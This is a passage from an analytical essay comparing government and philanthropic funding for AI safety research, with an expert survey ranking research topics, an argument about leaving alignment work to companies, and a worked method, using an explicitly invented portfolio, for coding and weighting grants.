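Governments give superhuman alignment a smaller share of their AI safety funding than these donors do, but the donors chose AI safety because they worry about advanced AI. Their grants show what people with that worry fund, and an official who doubts the danger has no obvious reason to copy them.

Other philanthropies make very different choices. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes a wave of donations for public-interest AI that has gone to policy research, advocacy, journalism, education and community work. It includes $73.5 million from the McGovern Foundation to 144 organisations. Comparisons with philanthropy therefore need to specify which philanthropies they cover.

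The benchmark could also shift quickly. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on AI resilience, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If 1% of that went to superhuman alignment, the $250 million would be about seven times the size of the Alignment Project.

### What experts would fund next

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 topics in AI reliability and security, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated topics in their own field from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. For importance, they rated how strongly they agreed that solving the topic's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of AI killing over 100 people or costing over $10 billion. For tractability, they rated how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable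 progress. Each topic's score was its average importance multiplied by its average tractability.

The table shows nine of the 76 topics that got enough ratings to rank.

| Rank | Topic | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
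| 15 | Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 |
| 40 | Explainability | 4.00 | 3.43 | 13.71 |
| 54 | Formal verification | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 |
| 65 | Robustness to altered inputs | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 |
| 72 | Control theory for AI safety | 3.09 | 2.60 | 8.04 |

These experts would probably object to much of what NSF funded, since many of its grantees came from control theory and formal methods. They would be happier with CAISI, the American testing centre, because six of their top ten topics involve better tests of dangerous abilities. They ranked testing and monitoring above both robustness to altered inputs and debate, so their ranking does not support a general shift of money from present systems to superhuman ones.

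Debate would probably do better over a longer period. The experts rated it slightly more important than control, but were less confident that $10 million would achieve much in two years. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions disadvantage long-term research, as short budget horizons do in government.

The ranking is fragile because only four people rated the importance of testing for deception. If one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, its score would have fallen to 18.06, level with the ninth-ranked topic. Of the respondents who described their employer, only one worked mainly for a government. Researchers may also overrate their own subject.

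The survey also can't show whether experts would rather fund work on the drone's classifier or work on debate, which is the comparison that matters most for military funding. Too few people rated robot safety or attacks on vision systems for O'Brien and colleagues to rank those topics.

### Leaving alignment to companies and philanthropies

A skewed government portfolio may be harmless if other funders support the work it neglects. Suppose a government spends $100 million on AI safety and gives 10% of it to alignment, while companies and philanthropies spend another $100 million and give 70% of theirs to alignment. Alignment then gets $80 million, or 40% of the total. If 40% is the best share, moving more government money into alignment would make the overall division worse.

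This division of labour makes sense for some military research. No software company has much reason to stop an enemy from fooling a truck classifier with painted roofs, so if the air force doesn't pay for that work, probably nobody will. O'Brien and colleagues also think governments are well placed to fund important topics that need far more than $10 million, such as protecting the supply chains behind AI systems. The argument is weaker when the military pays to secure the same kind of coding agents that companies already sell.

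It also assumes that companies will keep funding alignment and report honestly on what they find. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute found that large AI companies had weakened important safety commitments, and it gave no company a grade above C+. O'Brien and colleagues add that developers may want to satisfy regulators by understating their models' abilities, which gives them less reason to invest in finding hidden ones. Governments and philanthropies can pay outsiders to look for these hidden abilities.

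Companies may also keep their results secret. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that leading companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023. The drop was steepest at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons. An alignment method that one company keeps secret doesn't make its competitors' models safer. Government funding solves this problem only if the results are public, as AI Forge's should be.

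*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that universities should take on questions too speculative or too long-term to appeal to shareholders. Theories of hidden goals fit that description. Philanthropies could pay for such work instead of governments, but there are few of them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists only four grantmakers for mathematicians seeking funding: three philanthropies, including Coefficient Giving, and the British institute.

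Philanthropic money lets researchers avoid depending on the companies they want to examine. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) recommends it for that reason as the main funding for a body that would monitor for loss of control of AI. But it also warns that donors are not accountable to voters, are concentrated in the United States and Britain, and can withdraw their money faster than elections change a government. Direct funding by one government has a different drawback, since it may bring a national security perspective.

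Governments have not been much steadier than donors so far. NSF stopped after two rounds of safety grants, and Britain decided against a second Alignment Project in 2026. The better argument for state funding is that it adds another independent source. If a government and a philanthropy each have a 20% chance of withdrawing in a given year, and their decisions are unrelated, the chance that both withdraw that year is only 4%.

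*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that if the law required AI developers to carry insurance, insurers might also pay for safety research, perhaps through a single organisation. A single organisation would avoid duplicated work, but researchers would again depend on one funder.

### Following the money

A better comparison would start from grants instead of papers. NSF, the EU and Britain's research councils all publish databases of their awards, and many philanthropies list their grants. Researchers could randomly sample each funder's grants, using a definition of AI safety wide enough to include research on both the drone's classifier and debate.

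*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* cites an earlier analysis of two decades of EU research funding, which found that less than a third of AI-related calls mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics. Calls show only what a funder asked for, so awards are better evidence of the research itself.

Someone would then remove the funder's name and telltale phrases such as "mission agents" from each project description, and two other people would apply the three-way test to it. If they knew the funder, a coder who expects the military to fund reliability might classify a defence grant as reliability work. Coders would also need the full project description where possible, since titles can mislead.

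The coders' agreement needs careful measurement, especially for rare categories. Suppose each of them decides that five of 100 projects concern work beyond human judgement, but they never pick the same project. They still agree on 90 of the 100. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

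Chance agreement here is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so κ is about −0.05, slightly worse than guessing. Silva and Oduro's two models had a κ of 0.83 on a paper's broad topic but only 0.46 on whether safety was central to the paper. It could be at least as hard to judge whether a failure arises only where people cannot assess the output.

Next, the researchers would weight each award by its size. The following portfolio is invented.

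| Funder | Invented award | $ million | Occurs now | Grows with capability | Only where people cannot judge the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence agency | Recognising trucks in fog | 6 | Yes | No | No |
| Defence agency | Monitoring coding agents | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Defence agency | Judging proofs no engineer can follow | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Science council | Teaching robots without accidents | 3 | Yes | No | No |
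| Science council | Driving safely in rare weather | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Science council | Learning people's goals from examples | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Philanthropy | Debating science beyond experts | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Philanthropy | Finding hidden goals in agents | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Philanthropy | Explaining medical scans to doctors | 1 | Yes | No | No |

A funder's share for each column is the money in its awards marked "yes" in that column, divided by its total funding. For failures that grow with capability, the share is 40% for the defence agency, or (3 + 1) ÷ 10, 20% for the science council and 80% for the philanthropy. For failures that arise only where people cannot judge the output, the shares are 10%, 0% and 40%, in the same order. Counting awards instead of dollars would raise the defence agency's share from 10% to 33%, because its one award of this kind is small.

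The defence agency devotes a share of its portfolio to work beyond human judgement that is 30 percentage points smaller than the philanthropy's, and the science council's share is 40 points smaller. If real funders looked like this, a military mandate could not be the main cause of the skew, because the science council would have the larger gap despite having less of a military mandate. A larger gap at the defence agency would support the argument from national interest, but researchers would still need to see rejected applications, if funders would release them, to rule out a shortage of alignment proposals.

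The sample would have to be much larger than nine awards. If 2% of a funder's awards concerned work beyond human judgement, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them 36% of the time. A sample of about 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. It would still omit classified grants, as well as companies' internal spending unless companies disclosed it.
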